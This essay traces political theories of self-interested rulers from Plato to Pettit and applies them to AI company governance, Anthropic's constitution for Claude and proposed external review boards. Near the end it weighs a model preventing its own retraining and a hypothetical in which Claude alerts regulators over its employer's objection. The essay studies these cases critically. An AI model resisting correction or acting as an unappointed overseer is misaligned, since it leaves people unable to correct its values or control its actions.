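Socrates' one piece of evidence about real people is that nobody chooses to rule without pay, which he says implies that the benefit of ruling goes to the ruled. But Thrasymachus has just said that he knows very well that rulers hold office willingly. Socrates half concedes the point a page later, when he imagines a city of good men who compete to avoid office as eagerly as people now compete for it. A demand for wages also does not show that office brings no other profit, since an official may want both a salary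 and bribes.

The definition is still useful because anyone who accuses a ruler of corruption needs some idea of what the ruler was supposed to do. Thrasymachus cannot supply one, since on his view a tyrant who successfully robs the city is ruling well.

### Wages for people who do not want to rule

If ruling benefits only the ruled, a sensible person needs some other reason to do it. Plato has Socrates name money, honour, and a penalty for refusing as the three possible wages. The best people will not serve for money, because taking it openly would make them hirelings and taking it secretly would make them thieves. They do not crave honour either. They rule to avoid the penalty, which at its worst is "to be governed by someone worse". Good people therefore accept office as a necessary evil, when they can find nobody better or equally good to take it.

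Governing only to escape bad government is a self-interested motive but a fairly safe one, because the ruler gets nothing from office that other citizens do not also get. The motive is less reliable when several people are fit to serve. If ten citizens are equally good, each has reason to wait for another to serve, and an eleventh who badly wants the post may take it first. Reluctance is also a poor guide to ability, since many people are reluctant to do work they would do badly.

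### Guardians without property

Socrates goes on to design a city with a class of armed guardians, made up of senior rulers and younger helpers who carry out their decisions. He compares the helpers to sheepdogs and says the most shameful thing a shepherd could do is raise dogs that turn on the flock like wolves. Shorey calls the problem of finding capable and disinterested rulers the *pons asinorum* of political theory (the early test that defeats weak students), and thinks Plato designed the whole state to solve it.

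Selection starts in childhood. A guardian must hold on to the conviction that he should do what is best for the city, and Socrates lists the ways people lose a true belief. They may be argued out of it, forget it over time, give it up because of pain, or lose it to pleasure or fear as if under a spell. The city therefore exposes candidates to each of these, as trainers lead colts towards noise to see whether they take fright, and rejects those who give way.

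Socrates considers the right education the chief safeguard, but will not affirm that the guardians' education is the right one. He therefore adds rules about property (416d to 417b). Guardians may own only what they cannot do without, and their houses and storerooms must be open to anyone who wishes to enter. They eat together like soldiers on campaign. The other citizens pay them a wage in food, just enough to last the year with nothing left over. They may not touch or wear gold or silver, drink from it, or stay under the same roof with it.

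Socrates explains that a guardian who acquired land and money would become a householder and a farmer. He would also become the citizens' master and enemy, and would come to fear them more than any foreign army. The farmers and craftsmen keep their property, so the ban on guardians owning any is mainly a way to keep rulers disinterested, as Shorey stresses. The ban also prevents guardians from growing rich on their wage, because they cannot save it.

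Another rule deals with family loyalty, which would survive a ban on gold. In a founding myth that Socrates wants the whole city to believe, the god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the helpers, and iron and bronze into farmers and craftsmen. Gold parents sometimes have bronze children, so the rulers must examine their own children and, without pity, send the unfit ones to become farmers or craftsmen. Later in the dialogue, Socrates proposes abolishing separate families among the guardians.

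Adeimantus, Plato's brother, then objects that the guardians will not be happy (419a). The city belongs to them, but they get no lands, fine houses or gold from it, and seem to sit there like hired mercenaries. Before answering, Socrates strengthens the complaint by adding that mercenaries at least draw pay on top of their food, whereas the guardians cannot afford a private journey or a present for a mistress.

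Socrates answers that the founders are trying to make the whole city happy, not just one class. A sculptor would not paint a statue's eyes purple just because they are its most beautiful part, since they would no longer look like eyes. The city could also dress its farmers in robes and gold and let its potters lie on couches by the fire, but then it would have no farmers or potters. A cobbler who only pretends to be a cobbler does little damage, whereas false guardians ruin everyone. Socrates adds that he would not be surprised if the guardians turned out to be the happiest of all.

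He also explains why their wage should be moderate. A potter who grows rich neglects his work, and one too poor to buy tools does it badly, so the city must keep out both wealth and poverty.

All this gives the founders a reason to adopt the arrangement, but it gives the guardians, who have the weapons, no reason to put up with it.

### Rulers with something better to do

Book VII gives their reason. From the age of 20, the future rulers study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then spend fifteen years in military commands and junior offices. At 50, those who have done best at everything may spend most of their time on philosophy and take turns at governing.

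By then the philosophers would prefer not to govern. Socrates compares them to prisoners who have climbed out of a cave into the sunlight, and whom the city now orders back down. When Glaucon, another of Plato's brothers, protests that this wrongs them, Socrates repeats that the law aims at the happiness of the whole city. He adds that they owe the city a debt because it raised them to govern, while philosophers in other cities educated themselves and owe nobody anything.

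Socrates argues that philosophers' reluctance to rule is an advantage, because the cities with the least eager rulers are the best governed. People who are starved of goods of their own go into politics to seize some, and their fights over office destroy both them and the city. A city can be well governed only if its future rulers have a better life than holding office. The philosopher's life is the only one Socrates can think of that leads people to look down on political power (Republic 519c to 521b).

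The property ban stops rulers who want gold from getting it, whereas a better life elsewhere leaves them wanting little that office could offer. Rulers who long to be elsewhere might still govern carelessly, and Socrates offers only the brief assurance that the city will be giving just orders to just people. Their reason for serving has also changed since Book I, from fear of worse rulers to repayment of a debt. People feel this debt only if their education has succeeded, and Socrates had refused to guarantee that it would.

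### The *Laws* on unchecked power

Plato's last dialogue, the *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1926), is less hopeful about rulers. An unnamed Athenian, who is helping a Cretan and a Spartan plan a new colony, tells them that the god Cronos knew no human being can control all human affairs without becoming proud and unjust. Cronos therefore appointed spirits of a higher race to rule over people, just as people do not put oxen in charge of oxen. The story undermines Thrasymachus's comparison of rulers to shepherds, because a shepherd is of a different kind from his sheep, and no citizen stands so far above the others.

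Since the spirits are gone, the Athenian proposes that people obey the reasoning part of the soul, whose commands he calls law. He would give the highest office to the citizen who best obeys the laws, not to the richest, strongest or best born. He calls magistrates the servants of the laws and expects ruin wherever they control the law instead.

Book IX of Plato's Laws states the doubt about human nature more exactly (875a to d). People find it hard to understand that political skill aims at the public interest, and that private interests also do better when the public interest comes first. Even someone who fully understood this would not act on it for long once he held power without having to answer for it. His mortal nature would urge him on to "grasping and self-interested action". The Athenian allows that a person of divinely given ability would need no laws, because nothing ranks above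 knowledge, but he says such a nature exists nowhere "except in small degree". People must therefore accept law as the second-best guide, though it states only general rules and cannot provide for every case. David Hume later turned a similar suspicion into a rule for designing constitutions.

Book XII sets up a board of examiners to check the magistrates (945b to 948b). Each citizen nominates the man over fifty, other than himself, whom he considers the best. Repeated votes reduce the list to three. The city appoints twelve examiners in the first year and three in each later year, and they serve until they are 75. They divide the public offices among them, investigate each official's conduct, and post their verdicts in the marketplace.

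An official who disputes a verdict can take the examiners before a court of select judges. If he wins, he may prosecute the examiners, and if he loses, he pays double the original penalty (unless the penalty is death). Any citizen may also indict an examiner who has turned bad. Law-wardens (senior magistrates), retired examiners and the select judges hear the case. An examiner who loses forfeits his office and his honours, but an accuser who wins less than a fifth of the votes pays a fine of between two and twelve minas, depending on his property class.

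Plato avoids an endless series of overseers by letting examiners and courts judge one another. The design is imperfect because retired examiners help judge their successors. The fine for a weak accusation could also discourage a citizen who has good grounds for suspicion but little proof.

The examiners' reward is honour. They sit in the front seats at festivals, they alone wear laurel crowns, and the city names each year after the one it ranked first. They also receive grand public funerals. The best people in the *Republic* do not want honour, but the examiners have much of it to lose.

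A rule about oaths in the same book deals with conflicts of interest. Judges, umpires and people who vote for officials must swear an oath, because they have nothing obvious to gain from perjury. The two sides in a lawsuit may not swear, because people who could gain a large sum by firmly denying something will often lie under oath. The Athenian expects that if litigants were allowed to swear, almost half the citizens would be perjurers.

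### Did the *Republic* already have accountable rulers?

Melissa Lane argues in *Of Rule and Office* (2023) that Plato consistently thought of rule as a particular public office with limited powers. According to Pollaert's (2026) review in the journal *sehepunkte*, Lane starts from the Greek word *archē*, which can mean either this kind of office or rule in general. She challenges a common reading that Plato trusted wise rulers in the *Republic* and turned to law and accountable office only in the *Laws*.

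She argues that rule has a *telos*, or purpose, which is the good of the people ruled, and that it needs a *taxis*, an order of laws, limits and checks that keeps rulers directed towards that purpose. Even in the *Republic*, on her reading, neither knowledge nor virtue is enough to secure the purpose. Senior guardians select and supervise the junior ones, and all guardians depend on the other citizens for food because they own nothing. The checks in Plato's city come mainly from above, whereas in democratic Athens the ruled held officials to account through audits at the end of their terms.

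Karl Popper complained in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato asked who should rule, and so led political thinkers to neglect the better question of how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage. Pollaert lists this among the misreadings that Lane opposes. André Laks, whose *Plato's Second Republic* appeared in English a year before Lane's book, sees a wider gap between the *Republic* and the *Laws* than Lane does. According to a 2024 review of both books, Laks places the principle that power corrupts without accountability at the core of the *Laws*. He thinks the *Laws* goes beyond the *Republic* and conveys a sense of what is possible that the earlier work lacks. The reviewer finds the two scholars complementary and suspects that Laks overstates the difference between the dialogues.

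Lane's reading fits the junior guardians well. It fits the philosophers at the top less well, since the *Republic* describes no court that could try or remove them, whereas the *Laws* describes one for its examiners. The statement in Book IX of the *Laws* that nobody with unaccountable power will stay faithful to the public interest also goes further than the *Republic*, where Plato still hopes to produce such people by education. On that point the evidence favours Laks. But the property ban would make little sense if Plato had expected wisdom alone to keep rulers honest, which is strong evidence against Popper.

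Lane deliberately does not settle what the good is, but proposes that people can often distinguish care for the ruled from exploitation without a complete theory of it. Pollaert regrets that Lane did not develop this point. Lane's examples, quoted in the 2024 review, include officials at the top of a constitutional order who "refuse to recuse themselves in situations of conflict of interest". Nobody needs a theory of the good to see that something is wrong in such cases, but people may need one to judge an official who sincerely prefers one group of citizens to another.

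### Aristotle on whose advantage rule serves

Aristotle studied under Plato for about twenty years and kept the idea that rule has a proper beneficiary. His *Politics* (translated by Benjamin Jowett) separates kinds of rule by whom they benefit (III.6). A master rules a slave mainly for his own benefit, and cares for the slave only because he would lose that benefit if the slave died. The head of a household rules his wife and children for their good, or for the good of the whole family.

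Medicine and athletic training also aim at someone else's good, but Aristotle adds that the practitioner can share in that good, a point Socrates had set aside. A trainer sometimes exercises with the athletes, and a pilot, who is always on board, aims at the ship's safety and shares in it incidentally. Citizens who govern their equals are in the same position, so Aristotle's standard is the *common* advantage, which includes the ruler's share as a citizen.

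He uses it to classify constitutions (III.7):

| Who rules | For the common advantage | For the rulers' own advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy, for the benefit of the rich |
| Many | Constitutional government, or "polity" | Democracy, for the benefit of the poor |

A majority can misgovern as a tyrant does, by using office for its own benefit, so the number of rulers does not decide whether a government is just.

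Aristotle thought that citizens had once taken turns in office, each looking after the others' interests and expecting them to look after his later. He complained that by his own time, the profits of office made people want to hold it permanently, as if they were sick and only office kept them healthy. Taking turns gives an official a reason to be fair, since he will soon live under someone else's rule, but it does much less to discourage him from taking what he can before his turn ends.

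### Aristotle on property and poor officials

Aristotle doubted that common property would make rulers more careful of the public good (II.3 to 5). People look after what is their own, and what belongs to everyone gets "the least care", because each person assumes somebody else will see to it. For the same reason, a large staff of servants often does less than a small one. If a thousand citizens shared a thousand sons, all the citizens would neglect every son.

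Aristotle denied that private ownership caused lawsuits, perjury and flattery of the rich. He blamed wickedness, and observed that people who share property quarrel more than people who own it separately. He preferred that citizens own their property privately but let friends use it, and he thought that only education could teach them to do so.

These objections are stronger against communism in general than against Plato's guardians. The other citizens own and run the farms and workshops, while the guardians share meals, barracks and families. The objection about neglected sons therefore applies to the guardians more directly than the one about neglected property.

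Aristotle sharpened Adeimantus's complaint by arguing that a city can't be happy if its guardians are miserable. A number can be even when neither of its two parts is, as 4 is the sum of 1 and 3, but he held that happiness doesn't work that way. He also expected the propertyless guardians and the property-owning citizens to become two hostile cities. Shorey replies that Plato himself had described existing cities as divided between rich and poor, and that the objection assumes Plato's precautions will fail. Aristotle's stronger objection was that the same people would always rule, which would anger other spirited citizens who never got a turn.

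Aristotle found a real case of powerful officials without money in Sparta. Its five ephors controlled much of the city's most important business and were so powerful that even the two kings had to court them. The Spartans chose the ephors from the whole people, so the post often went to poor men, and Aristotle says their poverty made them easy to bribe (II.9). He reports that in a recent affair at Andros, ephors who had taken bribes did all they could to ruin Sparta.

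Poverty may not fully explain why the ephors took bribes. Sparta's elders came from leading families and held office for life, yet Aristotle says that many of them also took bribes and showed favouritism. He concluded that they should have had to answer for their conduct. The ephors are evidence against adopting only part of Plato's plan, by giving great power to people without wealth but leaving them to live in an ordinary economy. They do not refute the full plan, in which the guardians have a secure supply of food and nowhere to hide or spend a bribe.

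Aristotle drew a related lesson from Carthage, where people could buy the highest offices (II.11). He argued that people who have paid for an office expect to recover the cost. He thought it absurd to suspect a poor but honest man of seeking a profit but not a worse man who had paid for his post. He wanted the city to make sure that its best citizens had enough to live on, in and out of office. But he thought higher pay alone would not cure greed, because people want more once they are used to what they have (II.7).

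Aristotle agreed with Plato that ambition for office is a bad sign. He criticised the Spartans for making men canvass for a seat among the elders, because he thought the fittest person should serve whether he wants to or not. He argued that canvassing fills the council with ambitious men, and that most deliberate crimes come from ambition and avarice.

### Offices that bring no gain

Aristotle's remedy is to arrange every constitution so that officials cannot make money from their posts (V.8). He thinks this matters most in oligarchies. Ordinary people do not much mind being left out of government, he says, and may be glad of the time for their own work. But they are angry when they think officials are stealing public money, because they then lose both the honour of office and the profit.

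Aristotle argued that a city could satisfy both rich and poor if office brought no profit. Everyone would have the right to hold office, as democrats want, but the poor would prefer to attend to their own business, and the rich, who do not need public money, would serve. To catch thieves, he proposed that officials hand over public funds in front of the assembled citizens, and that tribes and other associations keep copies of the accounts. He also proposed that the law give honours to officials with a reputation for honesty.

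Under this arrangement, a rich official who draws no salary and steals nothing still gains from low taxes on land and strict laws on debt. By Aristotle's test, a government that served the rich in these ways would be an oligarchy even if no official stole public money. The poor would have a legal right to take part but could not afford to do so without pay.

Aristotle deals with that difficulty better in his discussion of courts (IV.9). Oligarchies fined the rich for not serving as jurors but paid the poor nothing, so the poor stayed away. Democracies paid the poor but did not fine the rich, so the rich stayed away. He suggested that a mixed constitution adopt both measures, so that juries would include both the poor, who came for the wage, and the rich, who came to avoid the fine.

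## Constitutions designed for self-interested rulers

Aristotle's fines and wages could fill a jury without relying on anyone's public spirit. The Scottish philosopher David Hume stated that approach as a general rule in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He endorsed a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who acts only from private interest, and should use that interest to make him serve the public. This is the *knave principle*. Without such a design, Hume argued, people can rely only on the goodwill of their rulers, which is no security at all.

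### Why assume the worst of honest people

Hume argued that governments should be designed as if everyone were a knave, even though most people are not. He found it strange that this maxim could be true in politics but "false in fact", and he gave two reasons for it. Honour restrains a person who acts alone, but a party member can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. Assemblies also decide by majority, so once self-interest sways more than half the members, the whole assembly acts as though none of them cared about the public.

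Suppose each member of an assembly of 101 has a 60% chance of voting from self-interest, independently of the others. Self-interested members will then form a majority about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, they will do so only about 2% of the time. Majority voting therefore makes assemblies worse than their members only if self-interest is already common, as Hume assumed. Party pressure is a better argument that assemblies are worse than their members, and it also applies to a company whose staff have worked together for months towards a launch.

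Hume's own example of a working check is awkward because it depended on conflicts of interest among members of the House of Commons, and also on some members who were not knaves. The House controlled the supply of money, so it could have stripped the Crown of all its powers. Hume argued that it held back because many members hoped for offices from the Crown. Together with the "honest and disinterested part of the house", these members gave the Crown enough votes to preserve the constitution. Critics called this corruption. Hume condemned private bribes but thought a mixed government needed some influence of this sort.

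### Madison on ambition and virtue

Alexander Hamilton, who co-wrote the *Federalist* essays with James Madison in defence of the proposed American constitution, borrowed the knave maxim from Hume. Madison worked out what it required of each office. He argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that written limits would not stop one branch of government from absorbing the others. He thought the people in each branch needed both the legal power to resist and a personal motive to use it: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

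Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. If the legislature could set a judge's pay at will, he wrote, the judge's independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". He made an exception for appointing judges, because their work needs special skill and because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

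OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fail this test because the executives who can reject its advice also influence its members' careers. The members may still give honest advice, but the structure gives them little reason to persist if the executives dislike it.

Madison also doubted that an absolute veto was the best defence for a weak branch, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

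Madison did not think that constitutional structure could replace good character. In *The Federalist 57* (1788), he wrote that every constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He expected several things to keep members of the House of Representatives loyal to the public. Voters would tend to choose people of merit, who would feel grateful for the honour and proud of the system that had raised them to office. Frequent elections would remind members that their power was temporary, and they would have to live under the laws they made.

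This last tie applies to AI executives in one respect, since an accident that threatened everyone would threaten them and their families too. But they would receive a much larger share of the gains from a successful launch than other people would, so facing the same danger does not give them the same reason to avoid it.

### Bentham and the junction of interests

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, held in *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number* (1830) that governments ought to pursue the happiness of the greatest number, but that rulers in fact pursue their own. His remedy was a "junction of interests", an arrangement under which rulers can serve themselves only by serving the public.

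Bentham saw two ways for a constitution to keep a ruler from acting on a harmful interest. It can outweigh that interest with a stronger one, or it can remove the ruler's power to act on it, so that the ruler has nothing to gain by trying. At an AI company, a clawback of past pay does the first, and a rule that excludes shareholders from release decisions does the second.

The claim that everyone acts from self-interest is false if it means that everyone is selfish, and trivially true if "interest" covers anything a person might want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, Bentham knew this and often mentioned his own philanthropy. He argued that the claim needed to hold in only a bare majority of cases to be a sound basis for designing institutions.

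Bentham also concluded that no constitution could join an absolute monarch's interest to the public's, because the monarch already has everything it could offer as a reward and nobody can punish him. AI companies are not in that position, because they still need investors, customers and computing power that other people control. But his argument implies that outsiders should secure their power to reward and punish an AI company while it still needs them.

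Bentham relied heavily on publicity to check governments that can be held to account. He wanted precise duties for each office, superiors who could punish neglect, open records and a free press. These would let the public act as an informal court, which he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. He proposed to examine candidates for office, but thought their knowledge would be worth little without "moral aptitude", a disposition to promote the general happiness. The encyclopedia points out that he did not consider how a government might secretly restrict the flow of information, or how special interests might dominate the press. The public faces the same difficulty when it learns about a model's safety tests from the company that ran them.

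### Smith's merchants and judges

The English East India Company, which had conquered Bengal, had a commercial interest opposed to its public duty. Adam Smith explained this conflict in *Of Systems of Political Economy*, Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). As sovereign, the company lived mainly on rent from land, so it gained when the country produced more and sold to more buyers. As a merchant, it wanted to buy cheaply in India and sell at a high price in Europe, so it gained by excluding competitors and limiting production.

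The merchant's interest prevailed. Smith reported that the head of a trading post would sometimes order a peasant to plough up a field of poppies and sow grain, supposedly to prevent a food shortage but really to raise the price of opium the official already held. When opium promised a large profit, the official would order grain replaced with poppies.

The company would have earned more in the long run by governing well. Smith thought it failed to see this because merchants habitually preferred a quick monopoly profit to a large and permanent revenue. An AI company also has a lasting interest in public trust, but if Smith was right, that interest may not be enough to guide people whose daily work is selling.

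The company's clerks had even less reason to govern well, because they traded for themselves and planned to go home rich. Smith wrote that once a clerk had left with his fortune, he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country. Orders from London could not stop clerks from trading ten thousand miles away, and gave senior clerks a pretext to oppress junior ones. Employees of AI companies who can sell their shares and leave have a similarly short-term financial interest, although a serious accident could still harm them after they left.

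Smith blamed the clerks' situation rather than their characters. "They acted as their situation naturally directed," he wrote, and their loudest critics would probably have done no better. He added that the same situation had made some of these merchants wise and resolute leaders in war.

Smith's discussion of judges in Book V shows how payment can support a public duty. Medieval kings and their deputies took presents from the people whose cases they heard, and a large present often bought a more favorable ruling than the case deserved. Governments later gave judges fixed salaries. Smith thought that fees could work just as well if the law set the amounts and the parties paid them to a court cashier. The cashier would pay the judges only after the decision, in proportion to the time each had spent on the case. A judge would then earn money by deciding cases, and would earn the same amount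 whichever side won.

Smith cited the high court at Toulouse, where a judge's net salary was about £6 11s. a year, roughly a footman's wage, and most of his income came from fees. Smith had never heard such courts accused of corruption. He also believed that English courts had become quicker and fairer by competing for cases and the fees they brought.

Courts that compete for fees have reason to favour plaintiffs, who usually choose where to sue. Smith overlooked this weakness, but he did notice that payment by quantity invites waste, since attorneys paid by the page had filled legal documents with needless words.

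The official with opium to sell profited from giving one order rather than another, while the judge at Toulouse earned the same whichever side won. A safety reviewer paid by the hour would be in the judge's position, but one who also owned shares in the company would, like the official, profit from some findings more than others.

### The salaried official

In his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel relied on salaries and secure careers to keep civil servants disinterested. He described them as a "universal class" who work for the general interest of society. The state pays them enough to live on, so they need not seek private profit from their posts. It selects them for proven ability, and they may not buy, sell or inherit an office. Hegel expected supervision from above and pressure from local associations to prevent abuses.

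In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber wrote that modern officials do not own their posts or the equipment they use. They receive a fixed salary and usually a pension, follow written rules, and advance through a career. Weber contrasted them with earlier office-holders who treated a post as a source of private income. But he warned that expert officials can use secrecy to protect themselves from elected politicians, who know less about the work.

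Karl Marx had already attacked Hegel's account in his *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1843). He argued that officials come to treat the state as their private property and confuse its purposes with their own promotion. Their superiors are poorly placed to correct this, because they belong to the same organisation and share its interest in secrecy.

Marx's objection shows that an official with no financial stake can still have a strong interest in protecting a department's reputation or enlarging its powers. If an AI regulator approved a model that later proved dangerous, its staff might be as reluctant to admit the mistake as the company would be. Salaries can still help prevent bribery, since an official who wants promotion will often resist a bribe that could end their career.

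### Whether rules for knaves produce knaves

All these designs assume that rewards and penalties leave people's sense of duty intact. The economist Bruno Frey disputed this in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). He argued that people's sense of duty weakens when they see that the law treats them as cheats. He thought a constitution should keep penalties but basically trust citizens and give them a real part in decisions. He cited evidence that Swiss cantons with more direct democracy had less tax evasion.

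The threshold model of release decisions shows why crowding out would matter for AI. A penalty increases *h*, the overseer's own loss from an accident, but the overseer discounts it by the probability of an accident. At a 1% risk, a $30 million clawback adds only $300,000 to the expected loss. If the clawback also reduces *m*, the value the overseer places on protecting others, by more than $300,000, the overseer becomes more likely to release the model. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where accidents are rare, because the penalty deters little and restraint depends mostly on the overseer's sense of duty.

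The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of them began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for collecting their children at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

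| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's extra time from a favour into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on parents losing their sense of guilt. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was trivial. On this account, the parents were calculating all along, and a much larger fine might have worked.

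*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern at another ten centres, using data on individual families. Lateness rose most in families that had often been late before the fine. This suggests that the fine mainly weakened the restraint of parents already inclined to be late, and did less to make punctual parents late.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in online surveys that described similar situations. Participants expected less lateness when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not change as the theory predicts. But people may not accurately predict their own behavior, so the surveys are weaker evidence of it than the field studies.

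Research in other settings has also produced mixed results. In a Swiss survey by Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, published in 1997, 50.8% of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste facility in their community, but only 24.6% did when the question included compensation. Samuel Bowles reports in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that Boston's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit in December 2001. The number of firefighters who called in sick that Christmas and New Year was ten times the previous year's. By contrast, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found in 2012 that rewards brought more donors to American blood drives, although some had switched from nearby drives that offered none.

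In a 2012 review of fifty experiments, Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes concluded that incentives often weaken social motives but sometimes strengthen them. None of this research involved people with millions of dollars at stake. It justifies caution about small penalties and rules that openly express distrust, but not relying on conscience in general.

### Choosing good people and still checking them

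In *Economizing on Virtue* (1995), the political theorists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin tried to combine Hume's caution with Madison's search for virtuous rulers. They assumed that people differ in how much they care about the public. Because virtue is scarce, they argued, institutions should place the people who have it where it is most useful, as well as rewarding and punishing everyone.

The form of payment can help with this selection. Suppose an AI company is choosing between two equally able candidates for safety reviewer, one who mainly wants money and one who mainly wants to do careful research. Large share awards will appeal more to the first, while a moderate salary with ample computing time and freedom to publish will appeal more to the second, even if both packages cost the company the same. But this works only if ambitious people do not want the same things as careful researchers,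 and a reviewer might value publication mainly as a route to a better-paid job.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), criticised rules designed mainly around the worst offender. Such rules can insult people who would have complied anyway, and may lead them to do only what the rules enforce. Pettit preferred to start with screening, which controls who gets an office and what options the office allows. He would then add sanctions that support people who already want to do their duty, such as public esteem, and reserve severe penalties for those who prove to be knaves.

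For release decisions, this could mean choosing reviewers with a record of reporting unwelcome results, publishing their reasoning under their names, and reserving dismissal or clawbacks for deliberate concealment. But if executives choose the reviewers, they can pick sincere people whose views suit the company, so Madison's rule about appointments would still be necessary.

### Enlightened absolutism at AI companies

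In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised constitution for Claude, its AI model. The document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, responded in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that the document was thoughtful but not a constitution, because Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it whenever it likes.

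Hall compared the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who supported religious tolerance and opposed torture. Frederick's good values did not bind his successors. Hall argued that a real constitution divides power, outlasts its authors and gives the people in charge reasons to comply. As an example of such reasons, he cited England after 1688, when the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of its loans, and a king who broke the bargain risked removal.

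Claude's constitution forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall considers this irrelevant, because Anthropic could retrain Claude to believe that whatever the company does is ethical.

The criticism applies more to the document than to the company. Anthropic remains subject to courts, customers and investors, and its trustees elect a majority of its board. It also chose the word "constitution" partly for its older sense of what a thing is made of, and did not intend the document mainly as a charter for governing the company. Hall replies that the ordinary controls on a company may stop working if it builds AI that can outwit regulators and competitors. This is Bentham's problem of the absolute ruler, and it is a good reason to create outside checks early, even if one doubts that any company will become so powerful.

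### A board that could delay a release

As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven members. Its only task would be to prevent dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee it access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. It could delay any deployment by 90 days pending an independent review, by its own vote or after a formal petition from employees. If Anthropic refused to grant that power, the board should at least be able to warn the public.

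A temporary delay avoids some of the dangers Madison saw in an absolute veto. A board might use it more readily, and could do less damage by misusing it. But in the earlier example, a 90-day delay would still cost about $3 billion, and would be worthwhile for the public only if the risk exceeded 1.5%. Board members who lose nothing by waiting might order a delay at a much lower risk. Hall leaves open whether the review would bind the company after the 90 days.

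He also does not say who would choose or pay the members. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* draws on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, which Hall also cites as a model. It argues that an AI company must not be able to control such a board by withdrawing its funds, and that the board should control its own membership and have standards the company cannot change for convenience. These conditions meet Madison's requirements on pay and appointment. But a board that chooses its own successors could drift away from the public, and Madison called a self-appointed authority a "precarious security" for that reason.

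Hall answers the objection that a company which restrains itself will lose to less careful rivals. He suggests that Anthropic could promise to accept outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind also agree to it, as countries do in arms control. He adds that credible limits might attract researchers and customers. The conditional promise is more convincing because it addresses rivals directly, but it achieves nothing until they agree. Hall concedes that no outside body yet has the technical skill to judge frontier models.

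Hall discloses that he is a paid consultant to Meta, a competitor of Anthropic, and to a16z crypto, an investment firm. He says his writing is independent of this work. Readers should judge the proposal on its reasoning rather than on that assurance, by the standard he applies to AI companies.

Other writers doubt that a private board would be enough. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, discusses reports that the American military kept using Claude to identify targets during strikes on Iran in March 2026, after a government-wide ban on the model. The article credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company had. But it argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI may select bombing targets, and that the decision should not depend on one chief executive's courage.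 *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues more broadly that the arrangement is authoritarian in structure, whatever its leaders intend, because the same company trains a model, owns the infrastructure and sets the terms of access.

Giving the power to governments creates a different danger. An article in Lawfare predicts that regulators will try to amend AI constitutions to limit models to particular values and viewpoints, because these documents shape how models behave. One of the threats Hall lists is a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible. A public body that could delay a release would be less dangerous in this respect than one that could rewrite a model's values.

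### Whether the model could be a check

Hall asks whether Claude should have some standing in Anthropic's governance if it is sophisticated enough to refuse the company's improper orders. He doubts that Claude is an agent in the philosophical sense, but follows the logic of the document. By that logic, Claude is a subject rather than a citizen, because Anthropic gives it elaborate responsibilities but no vote.

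Under the constitution, Claude may object to an order and decline to help, but may not resist when Anthropic legitimately decides to shut it down or retrain it. A refusal could still hinder executives who wanted help with a plainly illegitimate plan, because they would have to retrain the model or find people to do the work, and either would take time and create witnesses.

By Madison's test, however, Claude is a very weak check, because Anthropic appoints it, shapes its motives, and can change those motives after a disagreement. A model that could prevent such changes would be more independent, but people could no longer correct it if its values were wrong, which is the third of the dictatorships Hall wants to prevent.

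A scenario in another Lawfare article shows how hard it would be to define even a modest role. After months of working for a manufacturer, Claude pieces together that someone is falsifying the company's figures and that the local water supply has been contaminated for years. The manufacturer dismisses Claude's warnings. If Claude complies under protest, the public remains in danger. If it refuses to file the documents, the manufacturer can have someone else file them. If it alerts regulators, it might protect the town, but it would also be acting as an overseer that no public body had appointed, on evidence it might have misread.

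## Boards and trusts with no share in the profits

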